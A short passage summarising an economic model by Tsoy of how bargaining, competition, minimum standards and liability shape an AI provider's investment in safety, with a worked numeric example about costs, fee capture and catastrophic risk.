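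The provider still invests in safety because a safer model earns higher fees, but it may invest too little because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. As a simplified example, suppose safety work costs the provider 10 and saves its customers 20. If the provider can capture half of the saving in fees, it breaks even. If it can capture only 40%, it would earn 8, so it does not do the work. Competition has the opposite effect, generally leading firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

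In the model, minimum safety standards raise investment, but strict ones cut profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Making the provider liable for accidents leads to similar results.

In Tsoy's model, customers know how much the provider has invested when they negotiate the fee, so care is not hidden and the provider earns no rent from hiding it. Customers who could not see the investment would need an evaluator, and the provider could then game the evaluation. The model excludes catastrophic risks, where buyers do not represent the public well. If buyers in the running example bore a quarter of the harm, care would save them 5, so they would not pay 10 for it even if they could watch the developer take it.
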